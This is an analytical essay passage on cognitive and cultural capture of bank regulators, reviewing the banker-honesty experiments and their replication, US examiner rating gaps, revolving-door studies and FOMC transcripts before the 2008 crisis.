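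One experiment involved 128 employees of a large international bank, who had worked in the industry for 11.5 years on average. Sixty-one of them, chosen at random, answered seven questions about their work, such as their function at the bank. The other 67 answered seven questions unrelated to their work, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times, unobserved, and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, and participants knew beforehand which side would win. They received the money only if they did at least as well as a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial, a rule meant to imitate the competitiveness of banking.

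Nobody could tell whether an individual had lied, but honest groups should win about half their tosses. The bankers who had answered the ordinary questions reported 51.6 per cent wins, which is consistent with honesty. Those who had answered questions about their work reported 58.2 per cent. If half of this second group's tosses were losses, they reported about 16 per cent of those losses as wins. A difference this large between the two groups would arise by chance about 3 times in 100.

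Cohn and colleagues then ran the same test on 133 people from other industries and found no significant effect. They also tested 222 students, to see whether questions about banking merely made people think of money, and again found none. The bankers who had thought about their work agreed more strongly that financial success determines social status. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the business culture of banking undermined honesty.

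Vranka and Houdek (2015), in *Many faces of bankers' identity*, accepted the numbers but thought other explanations fitted them just as well as that conclusion. The public expects bankers to be dishonest, and bankers know it, so the questions about their jobs may have prompted them to act that way even if nobody at the bank approves of cheating. The ordinary questions might also have made the other group unusually honest. Students who answered ordinary questions reported winning 57.9 per cent of their tosses, about the same as the bankers who had been thinking about their jobs. The students could win only $5 a toss, however, and lower stakes are known to increase cheating. But a separate group of bank employees, asked to guess the result for the bankers who had answered ordinary questions, put it at 57.1 per cent, well above the true 51.6.

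*Dishonest or professional behavior?* (Stöckl, 2015) objects that the primed bankers may have been acting as their profession requires, and that the experiment can't separate this from a bad culture. These disputes matter less for the study of capture than for the reputation of banks, because on every reading except the one about the ordinary questions, a few questions about a person's job changed how they behaved.

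The more serious problem is that a later study did not reproduce the result. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, gave the same task to 620 bankers in the Asia Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. Both groups showed some signs of cheating, but thinking about work did not significantly increase it. In the Asia Pacific sample, bankers who had answered questions about their work reported only about one-tenth of a win more per ten tosses than the others, compared with about two-thirds of a win in the original study.

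A small sample can't explain the Asia Pacific result. The number of wins in ten fair tosses has a standard deviation of about 1.6, so with 334 bankers in one group and 286 in the other, chance would typically shift the difference in average wins by about 0.13. An effect as large as the original would have been five times that, and very hard to miss. The Middle Eastern sample was hardly bigger than the original study's, so its result is less informative. The questions there may also have failed to bring banking to mind. As a check, bankers filled in incomplete words, and the group that had answered questions about work produced no more banking words than the others. Rahwan and colleagues suspect that the puzzles were at fault. Given a gap to fill before "ock", 47 of 71 bankers wrote "clock" and two wrote "stock", perhaps because they worked for a commercial bank and not an investment bank.

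The later study also offered up to $140 instead of $200, and it was described to participants as being about norms and attitudes among professionals, while the first was described as a survey about life satisfaction. About 30 per cent of the Asia Pacific bankers said they had heard of research like it, but the effect was just as small among those who hadn't.

The most important difference may be which banks took part. Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 institutions, many of which worried about what the study might find. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, 14 were investment banks, and the only two that agreed were commercial banks. Rahwan and colleagues expect that only banks with a sound culture let them in. The original experimenters agreed in their reply that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less likely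 to take part. The failed replication therefore shows that the effect isn't general among bankers, but not that the first bank's result was a fluke. Similar selection could affect research on overseers, since an agency that suspects its staff are too close to the industry has good reason to refuse a survey.

### Minutes in a laboratory, years in an industry

Researchers randomly chose which bankers answered questions about their jobs, so the two groups differed beforehand only by chance. Careers can't be randomly assigned in a survey. The Dutch supervisors chose to work in finance, to leave it, and then to supervise it, and any of these choices might reflect the outlook that the survey later found in them.

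Experiments get this advantage by using a very weak version of the cause. Answering seven questions about a job is a poor substitute for doing it for five years. The questions also bring to mind an identity that a person already has, whereas research on supervisors mainly needs to explain how they acquire it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman did create a new allegiance, but it involved no old colleagues, shared training or reputation to protect.

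The real effect could be larger or smaller than in the laboratory. Years of contact could build much deeper loyalty than an experiment can. But supervisors work under written rules, and their colleagues and managers read their reports, while the coin-tossers knew that nobody could catch them.

The coin task also measures the wrong kind of failing. Someone who reports heads after tossing tails knows the report is false, but a supervisor who has absorbed the bankers' view of risk believes her report and would pass a test of honesty. The private valuations in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment are a closer match because the volunteers' error was in what they believed.

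An agency could go further than either method by assigning its examiners to banks at random, as the Swiss army did with its platoons, and comparing their judgements after several years. The agency would already have the examiners' reports, but researchers would still need access to them, and confidentiality prevented Veltrop and de Haan from linking their survey even to a performance rating.

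## Career and enforcement records: staff movement between regulators and banks

Under a 1994 law, federal and state supervisors in the United States take turns examining many of the same banks, and the Federal Reserve keeps the ratings they give. Other records show how officials voted and where they worked afterwards. Researchers can use these records to check whether officials with different ties decide differently on comparable cases, without asking the officials to describe themselves.

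One official may go easier on a bank than another does because she hopes to work there, worries that a crackdown will cost jobs in her state, or knows less and misses the problem. She may also have come to see risk as bankers do, which would be cognitive capture.

### Two examiners for the same bank

A US bank can have a federal or a state charter. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors: the state's banking department, and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The two sides take turns examining the bank, usually every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks, because Congress wanted to spare these banks from facing both in the same year. After each examination, the examiners rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) based on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A worse rating can raise the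 price of deposit insurance and hinder a merger.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010. A schedule determined who came next, so a bank couldn't pick a lenient examiner for a bad year, and there was no reason for federal exams to consistently fall when banks were weaker. The table shows which examiners changed the ratings.

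| Change in rating | By federal examiners (%) | By state examiners (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62 | 38 |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69 | 31 |
| Upgrades | 45 | 55 |

Federal examiners made about 1.6 downgrades for each one by a state examiner. The gap was wider for the Federal Reserve, which made 73 per cent of the downgrades among the banks it shared with state regulators. Most examinations did not change the rating. On average, when a federal examination came first, the rating worsened by about 0.07 of a point, then improved by about 0.05 at the state examination that followed.

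The gap was largest for management, the rating component that gives examiners the most discretion. Cultural capture would produce this pattern, but so would any other reason for leniency, because examiners have more room to be lenient where there is less to measure.

Banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned less after federal examinations than after state ones, though their lending didn't grow any more slowly. Some began to adjust in the two quarters before federal examiners were due, which suggests they knew the federal examiners were stricter. If so, they looked healthier by the time those examiners arrived, and the gap between federal and state ratings understates the difference in strictness. On the other hand, federal examiners may sometimes have marked a bank down because they expected the state to be lenient next time.

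Agarwal and colleagues argue that the gap reflects state leniency and not just federal harshness, because it was wider in states where more banks failed. A failure rate one standard deviation higher went with a gap about 40 per cent wider. But a weak local economy could cause both the failures and the leniency. They also found that a bank was more likely to become a "problem bank" if federal examiners had previously rated it worse than state examiners had. This evidence is not fully independent, since a problem bank is one that supervisors have rated 4 or 5. Losses on the FDIC's sales of troubled banks' assets are a better measure, and they were also larger in states with wider gaps.

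Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves leniency caused the harm. The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* says only that inconsistent supervision "may" make regulation less effective. One of its four authors worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the result reflects well on his employer. But outsiders could hardly have obtained the ratings, and the fixed schedule is a strong research design regardless of who uses it.

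### Why state examiners were more lenient

The schedule shows that state examiners were more lenient, but not why. To find out, Agarwal and colleagues looked at which states had the widest gaps and when. This evidence is weaker because states differ in many ways.

Concern for the local economy is the best-supported explanation. The gap was about 50 per cent wider where unemployment was one standard deviation higher, and about 20 per cent wider where house price growth was one standard deviation lower. It was also wider for privately held banks than for listed ones. This could be because private banks are more likely to have local owners, or because listed banks are easier to judge, since investors put a price on their shares.

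Examiners' knowledge also mattered. State examiners' ratings were closer to federal ones in states that spent more of their budget on training and in states where more examiners had over five years' experience. If long exposure to bankers made examiners lenient, the experienced ones should have been more lenient. However, they had not necessarily spent those years with the same banks.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the hope of a job in finance made state examiners lenient, using online CVs to work out what share of examiners later moved into the industry. Leniency was greatest in the states where few examiners made that move, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. They infer that banks hire the better examiners, who are also the stricter ones. Local economic conditions might also explain the pattern, since a depressed state has fewer bank jobs for examiners to move to and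 more reason to be lenient with its banks.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that there is no support for the "corruption" hypothesis, in which they include capture by the industry. Their 2012 draft had said that capture explained some of the differences between states. The later conclusion rests partly on measures such as the number of officials convicted of corruption and a ranking of states' integrity laws, none of which was associated with leniency. But a state with honest officials and strict rules on gifts could still employ examiners who think just like the bankers they visit, so a null result on these measures is almost no evidence for or against cultural capture.

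Some of the evidence also fits material capture. States charge banks for supervision in proportion to their assets, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC don't charge for examinations. State examiners were about 30 per cent more lenient towards banks that were one standard deviation larger. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect the fees, but large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand.

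Even the unemployment result is ambiguous, because we can't tell from the ratings why an examiner was lenient. A state examiner who goes easy on a bank in a recession may be weighing local jobs, which many people would want her to do, or she may be accepting the assurance of a banker she has known for years that the loans will recover.

### Officials who leave for industry

If officials trade leniency for jobs, their decisions should change as the job gets closer. Cohen (1986), as summarised by Lucca and colleagues, studied votes on the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephones. Commissioners who later worked in the industry voted more in its favour in their final year in office.

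Lifelong sympathy with broadcasters can't explain a commissioner's late shift toward them, because she would have voted with them throughout. The obvious explanation is that she hoped for a job, but she might also have come to share the industry's view during her term and gone to work there as a result. Researchers also learn who took an industry job only after the fact. The design can't show whether the sympathy led to the job or the prospect of the job produced the sympathy.

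Lucca and colleagues looked for a similar trade across whole agencies. They collected about 34,000 CVs of current and former employees of the US banking regulators from a professional networking site and followed their moves from 1988 to 2013. They measured strictness by counting the severe public orders, such as orders to cease and desist from unsound practices, that each federal agency issued in each state and year.

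In places and years with more enforcement orders, more people joined the agencies from the private sector, and slightly more left for it. That fits regulatory schooling better than the idea that regulators trade leniency for jobs. But the number of orders is a rough measure of strictness because it also depends on how many banks are in trouble. A lenient agency in a crisis may issue more orders than a strict one in a boom. The sample also included all kinds of employees, and about 60 per cent of the profiles came from the Federal Reserve, where many staff never examine a bank.

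The CVs show that in an average year about 9 per cent of the working people in the sample moved between regulation and the private sector, in either direction. That was less than half the rate at which people changed jobs within the private sector. But stays in regulation were getting shorter. About 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with an estimated 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. Employees with postgraduate degrees, who may have been best equipped to challenge a bank's experts, stayed about two years less than the others.

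Agencies hired more people from outside during the last recession and in the years after it. If the Dutch survey is right that earlier work in finance leaves some loyalty behind, agencies may have hired more people with that loyalty just when they were being toughest. This does not show that the loyalty is harmless, because the banks' troubles probably caused both the hiring and the enforcement orders, and the "private sector" jobs in the CVs include some that had nothing to do with banks.

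In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster found that the number of top executives with regulatory experience per firm rose by 24 per cent from 2001 to 2015. Among the 994 listed financial firms in their data, 31 per cent had at least one director or senior executive who had worked at a financial regulator such as the Federal Reserve, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. When firms announced such a hire, their share prices rose by an average of 0.6 per cent relative to the industry.

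The firms' later behaviour suggests that they hired for skill rather than favours. In the quarter after the hire, market and balance-sheet measures of their risk fell, and they did more to manage risk. The change was greatest when the recruit came from an agency that directly monitors firms' risk. A firm that had bought protection from its regulator would have had more reason to take risks.

The firm may have decided to become safer before it hired the official, in which case hiring her was a sign of the change and not its cause. Investors may also have judged the firm safer because they expected regulators to treat it leniently, though this wouldn't explain the extra risk management. If she did change the firm, she brought a regulator's outlook to it, which is the opposite of cultural capture. The study doesn't show how she treated the firm before she joined it, so it can't establish whether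 she was lenient.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with Cohen's. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that the revolving door covers different practices. A commissioner with a vote can do far more for a company in her last year in office than a junior examiner can, and a bank may value the examiner mainly because she understands capital rules.

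### The Basel Committee review

*Lessons on supervisory effectiveness* (Badev, Baztán Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on what makes bank supervision work. It is a working paper for the Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from the main financial centres agree common standards. Badev and colleagues describe the results on whether revolving doors contribute to capture as "rather mixed". In a list of topics for future research, they say that the limited literature found "little evidence for concern". All twelve authors work for central banks or the European Banking Authority, and the paper presents their own views, not the Committee's.

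The review's verdict fits the evidence on jobs better than the evidence on familiarity. The review says there is some evidence that supervisors can get too familiar with their banks, but the study it cites next, by Lucca and colleagues, didn't measure familiarity. It also cites Kane (1992), who found that career concerns encouraged supervisors to delay action against failing savings banks in the 1980s. That finding supports hoped-for jobs as an explanation but is hard to reconcile with the CV evidence.

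Lim and colleagues (2019), as reported by Badev and colleagues, examined relationships more directly by studying banks whose directors also held public service positions in the Federal Reserve. Riskier banks would normally be expected to rely less on borrowed money, but this link was weaker at the connected banks, which also shifted more of their risk onto the public safety net. This could happen without any examiner hoping for a job at a bank. Supervisors may have trusted or deferred to a bank whose director was a colleague. But the director may also have learned how supervisors think, and prominent banks may be more likely both to win such positions and to take more risk.

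Lambert (2018), also in the review, found that US banks that lobbied became riskier, expanded faster in the year before the crisis and performed worse. Lobbying costs money, and banks with risky plans have more reason to do it, so the finding is weak evidence on whether regulators came to think like bankers.

The review's other evidence on familiarity is anecdotal. UK regulators reported in 2015 that supervisors had a better relationship with HBOS, which nearly collapsed in 2008, than with its peers. Badev and colleagues also cite a warning from Zamorski (2015) that examiners who stay with one institution for many years may assume its controls are adequate because they can't compare it with others. This describes cognitive capture without friendship, but it is based on experience rather than measurement.

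### Why these records rarely reveal a shared outlook

Mosk (2021), in *Captured by financial institutions*, distinguishes trades of favours from cultural capture. Researchers who study favours often treat an official's sympathy with the industry as a confounding factor and try to remove its influence. Mosk gives an example from his research with Adams on US trade associations, which compared the positions ten financial associations took on bills in 631 letters to Congress with how members voted. One congressman received 55 per cent of his 2016 campaign contributions from finance, but his family also owned a community bank and he had long supported such banks.

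Adams and Mosk followed each member over time to separate the effect of money from that of conviction. When the associations' contributions rose by one standard deviation, the same member became 1.8 percentage points more likely to vote for a bill the associations supported. Because this method only measures changes, it rules out fixed convictions as an explanation, but it also can't detect whatever influence the congressman's family background had on him. Cohen's comparison of late votes with earlier ones has the same limitation.

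The bank ratings identify the agency that led each examination, but Agarwal and colleagues didn't match them to the examiners' careers. So they could tell that state examiners were more lenient, but not whether former bankers were more lenient than colleagues who had spent their whole careers in government. Former bankers might also be better at finding problems, as the Dutch authorities hope when they recruit them, and a comparison of average ratings wouldn't separate that skill from leniency.

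Comparing federal and state ratings cannot reveal an outlook that both sets of examiners share. Suppose a bank deserves a 4 because house prices are about to fall, but federal and state examiners have both learned to expect prices to hold up. The federal examiner gives the bank a 3 and the state examiner gives it a 2. The one-point gap measures only the state examiner's extra leniency, so the federal examiner looks strict even though her rating is also a point too lenient. If the bank later fails, the failure may expose the mistake, but a deep recession can also bring down banks that deserved their good ratings.

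## Transcripts and documents: central banks and market-efficiency thinking before 2008

Comparing bank examiners' ratings won't reveal an outlook they all share, but that outlook may show up in what officials tell one another. The Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates, and its meetings include the seven governors and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks. The Federal Reserve releases a transcript of each meeting five years later. Researchers have searched the transcripts from the years around the 2008 crisis to find out how much officials knew about the risks in mortgage finance and why they weren't more worried.

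### Market-efficiency thinking

Economists call a financial market efficient if its prices already reflect the available information. If the housing market is efficient, an official who thinks house prices are 20 per cent too high is probably mistaken, because investors with money at stake have seen the same figures. Before 2008, policymakers often combined the belief that markets are efficient with the belief that firms control their own risks, since a bank's owners and lenders lose money if it fails. Many also believed that banking was made safer by securitisation, in which a lender sells its loans into a pool and investors buy rights to the borrowers' payments. They expected the risk to end up with investors who could bear it, so that a local slump would no longer ruin the local bank.

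*What Were They Thinking* (Golub, Kaya and Reay 2015) describes how a typical mortgage pool divides its losses. "Equity" investors absorb losses up to about 3 per cent of the pool, and "mezzanine" investors absorb the next 15 to 20 per cent. The "senior" investors, who hold about 80 per cent of the pool, lose money only after that, so rating agencies typically gave their securities the top grade.

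An invented example shows how much the risk to senior investors in a mortgage pool can depend on whether defaults are independent. Suppose a pool holds 100 equal mortgages, each with a 5 per cent chance of default, and a default wipes out the whole loan. The senior investors lose money only if more than 20 borrowers default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is about one in 50 million. Now suppose that 4 per cent of borrowers usually default, but there is a one in 26 chance that house prices fall nationally and 30 per cent default. The average default rate is still 5 per cent, but the senior investors now have about a one in 26 chance of losing money.

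Nobody assumed complete independence, but the high ratings did rely on defaults staying weakly linked.

### Models without banks

The economists who advised central banks had learned to think about the economy with models that mostly left banks out. The standard academic type was the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. It is dynamic because it follows the economy over time, and stochastic because random shocks hit it. General equilibrium means that it works out all the markets together, assuming that households and firms plan rationally. A simple textbook version has two equations, in which a prime marks the value people expect next period:

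- **Spending:** x = x′ − σ(i − π′ − r). Here x is the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it can sustain. It shrinks when the interest rate i, after subtracting expected inflation π′, rises above r, the rate that would keep output at its sustainable level.
- **Prices:** π = βπ′ + κx. Firms raise prices faster when they expect inflation or when demand is strong.

The Greek letters σ, β and κ are fixed numbers. The central bank chooses i to keep down a measure of its losses, which Buiter writes in the usual form as the sum over time of

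L = (π − π*)² + ωx²

where π* is the inflation target and ω is the weight the bank gives to output.

None of these equations contains a bank's capital, its debts or the chance that it fails. A banking crisis could enter this model only as an unexplained fall in r, which means people suddenly want to spend less, and no other variable would move beforehand as a warning.

More elaborate models existed, including one that Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006, had helped to build in the 1990s and that gave credit a larger role. Golub and colleagues treat this model as an exception and say that most DSGE models had minimal financial sectors.

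The Fed's staff based their forecasts on a different model, FRB/US, which had a similar gap. Falling house prices affected its results mainly by making homeowners poorer, so they spent less. In September 2007, with markets already in trouble, the research director David Stockton told the FOMC that much of what had happened "doesn't even directly feed into our models".

### Counting words and sorting topics

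Golub and colleagues used text-analysis software to count words in the transcripts of every FOMC meeting from 2003 to 2007. Terms related to inflation usually appeared hundreds of times per meeting, and terms related to growth nearly as often. Subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit), collateralised debt obligations (securities built from slices of other securities) and credit default swaps (a kind of insurance against default) rarely came up before 2007. The researchers extend the count in a VoxEU summary and find that mentions of the last two rose in 2007 and fell again in 2008, when the committee was fighting the crisis.

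Researchers also looked for signs that the Fed remembered Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in September 1998 after borrowing heavily to bet on small price differences. The Fed arranged for a group of banks to rescue it. A Fed official told the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) that the fund's off-balance-sheet leverage was 100 to 1 or 200 to 1, and that he didn't know how to calculate it. Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, said that the list of banks that had missed this was "just mind boggling". One governor, Laurence Meyer, complained that reporters had known more about the fund than he did, and said the episode was important to study.

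But after a follow-up conference call, LTCM came up at FOMC meetings only twice between 1999 and 2006, both times in passing. Golub and colleagues searched the Fed's catalogue of its publications from 1998 to 2008 and found the case in 12 of 14,253 documents.

That is less than 0.1 per cent, but the catalogue covers everything the Fed's economists wrote about, including many subjects unrelated to hedge funds. The search may also have missed brief mentions inside longer papers. The transcripts are better evidence because the committee had called the episode important and then hardly returned to it. But the FOMC's main job is setting interest rates, so inflation was bound to dominate the count.

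In *Seeing Like the Fed* (2017), the sociologists Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz used theories of culture and cognition to interpret the transcripts. The working paper that preceded it, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2014), analysed the meetings from 2000 to 2008 with a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together. The language of macroeconomics dominated throughout. The committee discussed the housing market, subprime lending and the securities made from the loans, but as separate subjects, and never connected them into one story. Fligstein and colleagues think this was because macroeconomics gave members no way to do so.

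The two versions of the working paper's abstract differ on how long the committee failed to see the crisis. According to the version in the working-paper series, members had little recognition of a serious meltdown even after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. According to the version on a sociology blog, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014), they had little recognition of a serious crisis as late as December 2007. The December date is easier to defend. Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chairman of the Fed, wrote in *Federal Reserve Policy Before, During, and After the Fall* (2014) that the committee only really seemed to "get it" that month. The economist Brad DeLong, who read the 2008 transcripts for *Revisiting the Fed's crisis* in The Jordan Times, thought several members, including Janet Yellen and Eric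 Rosengren, understood the situation by then, though most did not.

A topic model can show that members discussed mortgages and derivatives separately, but not why. Macroeconomic training could have kept the subjects apart, but so could the meeting format, in which members took turns giving prepared remarks.

### The June 2005 meeting

The FOMC discussed housing at length in June 2005, when the press was already worrying about a bubble. Joshua Gallin, a staff economist, warned that houses might be overvalued by as much as 20 per cent, based on the ratio of prices to rents. Richard Peach of the New York Fed thought that solid fundamentals could explain the prices. Another economist reported that mortgage insurers had a historically large cushion against losses. Glenn Rudebusch of the San Francisco Fed said that a bubble might lead to a financial crisis, and his colleague John Williams countered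 with simulations from FRB/US, the Fed's model of the economy. Those simulations were always likely to be reassuring, because in FRB/US falling house prices matter mainly by reducing homeowners' spending.

The committee's members disagreed too. Governor Susan Bies pointed out that adjustable-rate mortgages had risen from 16 to 50 per cent of new loans in a year, and that private firms were securitising many of the riskier loans. She asked whether supervisors could fault a bank for "responding to a market need when it is offloading the loans and the risk". Governor Mark Olson wondered whether the investors who bought these securities would be the last to recognise the risk in them. But two Reserve Bank presidents called the staff presentations comforting or reassuring. By the end of the second day, Bies was "not overly concerned", because banks had record profits and plenty of capital.

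The most revealing sentence in the discussion is in Bies's question, which takes for granted that supervisors need not worry about a risk once it is off a bank's books. But Golub and colleagues note that the banks the Fed oversaw were deeply involved in the market for these securities, and Blinder adds that many of the biggest had set up heavily indebted investment vehicles off their balance sheets.

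Bernanke used the same reasoning in December 2006, when he compared the weak housing side of the economy, about 15 per cent of it, with the other 85 per cent. The comparison made sense if housing could hurt the rest of the economy only by shrinking, but it left out the possibility that mortgage losses would disable the lenders on whom the other 85 per cent relied.

### Buiter's accusation and Blinder's reply

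Buiter accused the Fed of cognitive capture three weeks before Lehman failed, writing in his Jackson Hole paper that "the Fed listens to Wall Street and believes what it hears". He thought bankers had exaggerated how much their troubles would hurt everybody else, and that officials had believed them.

Buiter's main evidence was what the Fed had done since the previous August. It had cut its interest rate by 3.25 percentage points, including a cut of 0.75 points decided on 21 January 2008 at an unscheduled meeting. He could find no news to justify the January cut except falling share prices in Europe and fear that the fall would spread to the United States, where markets were closed for a holiday. He also objected to how the Fed valued the securities it accepted as collateral from investment banks. When a security was hard to price, the Fed relied on a valuation from a firm acting for the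 borrower, which encouraged the borrower to hand over its worst assets at a generous price.

Buiter also compared the Fed with the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of England, neither of which supervised banks. He thought both had done better than the Fed on inflation and growth, and in avoiding incentives for future recklessness. But three central banks are a small sample, and their legislators had given them different goals. The Fed has to pursue maximum employment as well as stable prices, while the others had to put prices first, so the Fed would probably have cut rates faster anyway. Buiter also blamed the Fed's record partly on six technical errors, such as overestimating the effect of house prices on the economy, which officials could have made without listening to bankers.

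Blinder, the paper's official discussant, joked in his *Commentary* (2008) about the nerve it took to criticise the Fed so harshly with "black bears on the outside" and the FOMC on the inside. He thought the Fed had done fairly well in the circumstances, and defended it with a parable that Credit Writedowns' *Ben Bernanke* (2008) quotes. In one version, a Dutch boy sees a leak in a dike but remembers that plugging it would reward the builders' shoddy work, so he walks on, and everyone drowns, including him. In the other, he plugs the hole with his finger until help arrives.

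The parable is a good answer to the complaint that rescues encourage recklessness, but it doesn't answer the charge of capture, because a boy who had spent all his time with the dike's builders might also have plugged the hole. Buiter added a note to his revised paper saying that Blinder had shown "you can be both extremely funny and quite wrong".

Later events supported Blinder more than Buiter. The Fed's rate was close to zero by December 2008, and in his 2014 paper Blinder judged that the Fed had been slow to start cutting. If it cut too little in 2007, the cuts that followed are weak evidence that it was too sympathetic to Wall Street. Some members in the transcripts also seem to have had very little such sympathy. Uneasy Money's *Exposed* (2014) quotes Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Richmond Fed, who wanted in 2008 to be ready to raise rates "even if financial markets are not yet tranquil".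 Buiter's objection to the collateral terms is harder to dismiss, since a necessary rescue can still be too generous.

Blinder was much harsher about the years before the crisis. He gave the Fed and the other US bank regulators a failing grade for ignoring warnings about mortgage lending, some of which Governor Edward Gramlich had made as early as 2000. He wrote that the regulators already had enough legal authority to act but "just didn't use it".

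Buiter complained that the Fed had been too alarmed, while the studies of the transcripts found that it hadn't been alarmed enough. Capture could explain both, if officials believed the bankers who told them before 2007 that the risks were under control, and believed them again when they predicted disaster. But capture is hard to refute if it can explain both too little alarm and too much.

### Greenspan's testimony and the Turner Review

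In October 2008, Greenspan, who had retired from the Fed in 2006, told a House committee that banks' loan officers had known far more about their borrowers and the risks than the Fed's best regulators could. He also admitted that he "made a mistake in presuming" that self-interest made banks and other firms the best protectors of their own shareholders.

Greenspan did not think markets were always right. In a May 2005 speech, he warned that the failure of a leading derivatives dealer could cause losses for others, and that firms might be underestimating this danger. His view was closer to a belief that the people who ran banks would usually do better than those who supervised them. That belief gives examiners a standing reason to defer to banks, whether or not prices are efficient.

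Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), described similar beliefs in the Turner Review, his official report on the crisis, in March 2009. He said that regulators had assumed that market prices were a good guide to value, that securitisation had made the financial system more stable, and that market discipline would restrain harmful risk-taking. The FSA had therefore relied mainly on a bank's managers to judge whether its business was sound. In a 2010 commentary excerpted on Softpanorama, Howard Davies, who ran the FSA from 1997 to 2003, denied that the industry had bought its regulators but admitted to "intellectual capture".

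These statements are useful because officials rarely describe their own premises, but all three men spoke after the crash. A regulator who has failed may find it easier to say that he believed a respectable theory than that he was negligent or too friendly with bankers. Turner and Davies also described much the same thing differently, Turner as a mistaken theory and Davies as a form of capture.

### Four explanations

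Golub and colleagues compared several explanations for the Fed's lack of concern and gave organisational routines an important role. Capture by the banks, forecasting error and a belief shared across economics can each explain part of the record too.

Greenspan's trust in loan officers and Bies's question about faulting a bank are what one would expect if Fed officials had adopted the banks' outlook. But the FOMC wasn't hearing mainly from financiers. The Fed collects reports from local businesses before each meeting, and in four sets from 2005 and 2006, contacts in manufacturing, retail and similar trades outnumbered those in finance by about seven to one. Still, a few calls from the heads of large banks may have influenced the Fed more than dozens from shopkeepers. Golub and colleagues found no sign of corruption, but they wouldn't expect public documents to show it. They consider cognitive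 capture much more plausible, though hard to prove.

By one calculation, almost two-thirds of the Fed's top officials had doctorates in economics by the late 2000s. Greenspan and Bernanke agreed that it was better to clean up after a bubble than to burst it, and the mild recession after the dot-com crash seemed to prove them right. Economists across the profession shared this belief. In August 2008, many of those at Jackson Hole still thought that authorities could prepare only imperfectly for turmoil and would have to clean up afterwards, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Deep questions from Jackson Hole* (2008). The International Monetary Fund, whose economists had similar training, held much the same view of the risks.

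No one mentioned the efficient markets hypothesis by name at any FOMC meeting from 1996 to 2007, but this is weak evidence against its influence, because people seldom name an assumption that everyone in the room shares. A better objection is that economists disagreed. Claudio Borio and William White spoke about financial instability at the Fed's Jackson Hole conference in 2003, and Raghuram Rajan warned about bankers' incentives there in 2005, so officials had heard the opposing case and were not persuaded.

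FOMC members spoke in turn for about five minutes each, which made it hard to build on one another's concerns. In September 2005, when Bies asked about the new markets for mortgage securities, Greenspan followed with "shall we break for coffee?" Staff from the Fed's division of bank supervision attended only a handful of FOMC meetings between 1996 and 2007. Rosengren, the Boston Fed's president, suggested in March 2008 that they might attend more often.

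Members also clearly relied on the staff forecast, known as the Greenbook. Golub and colleagues classified more than 60 per cent of references to it as supportive, although the categories in their chart add up to 59. Of that total, 25 points were "passive agreement", in which a member mentioned a forecast without questioning it. Without passive agreement, the supportive share falls to 34 per cent, against 15 per cent for disagreement and criticism. The larger figure therefore overstates how much members endorsed the forecast.

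The June 2005 meeting is the main difficulty for this explanation. Five staff reports on housing replaced the usual routine, supervision staff were in the room, and members had plenty of time to express doubts, but most still came away reassured. The routines may explain why worries faded after other meetings, but they don't explain this outcome.

The members may have weighed the evidence fairly and simply made an unlucky forecasting error. The staff economists who spoke in June 2005 disagreed about a difficult question, and Golub and colleagues don't claim that the Fed could have predicted the crisis. But they object more to its failure to investigate than to its forecasts. The Fed had seen LTCM's lenders lose track of their exposure, so it had reason to study how banks were exposed to one another, whether or not it expected house prices to fall.

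If the errors were honest and unrelated, some should have reflected too much worry about banks. Instead, nearly all the doubts that members raised in 2005 and 2006 gave way to reassurance. But members were repeatedly judging a single housing boom using the same forecasts, so their errors are closer to one mistake than to a dozen separate ones.

The transcripts fit a shared professional belief better than they fit deference to bankers, and the committee's routines probably protected that belief from challenge. But this is a judgement about which ideas influenced the discussion, and the officials might have acquired those ideas in several ways.

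### Where the belief came from

A transcript records what an official said, but not whether the idea came from a textbook or a banker. Officials also knew the public would eventually read their words, which gave them a reason not to mention whose opinion they were repeating.

Other documents sometimes help show where a belief came from. Bernanke and the economist Mark Gertler published their case against using interest rates to fight bubbles in 1999 and 2001, and Bernanke joined the Fed's board in 2002. He can't have picked up that view from the banks he later oversaw, though he presented the first paper at a Fed conference. His belief, at least, seems to have come through academic economics.

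Even if a belief came from economics, the financial industry may still have influenced it, because the two fields overlapped. LTCM's founders included finance theorists who won the Nobel Prize and a former Fed governor. Banks hired economists with the same doctorates as the Fed's staff and used related theories to price securities.

Researchers could make some progress by comparing what members said with their careers, which the studies of the transcripts don't do. If people who have worked in banking keep the industry's outlook, former bankers should have raised fewer doubts than academics. But Bies, who came to the Fed after being in charge of risk management at a Tennessee bank, warned about mortgage securities more persistently than almost anyone else on the committee.

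## An official evaluation: the IMF's surveillance before the 2008 crisis

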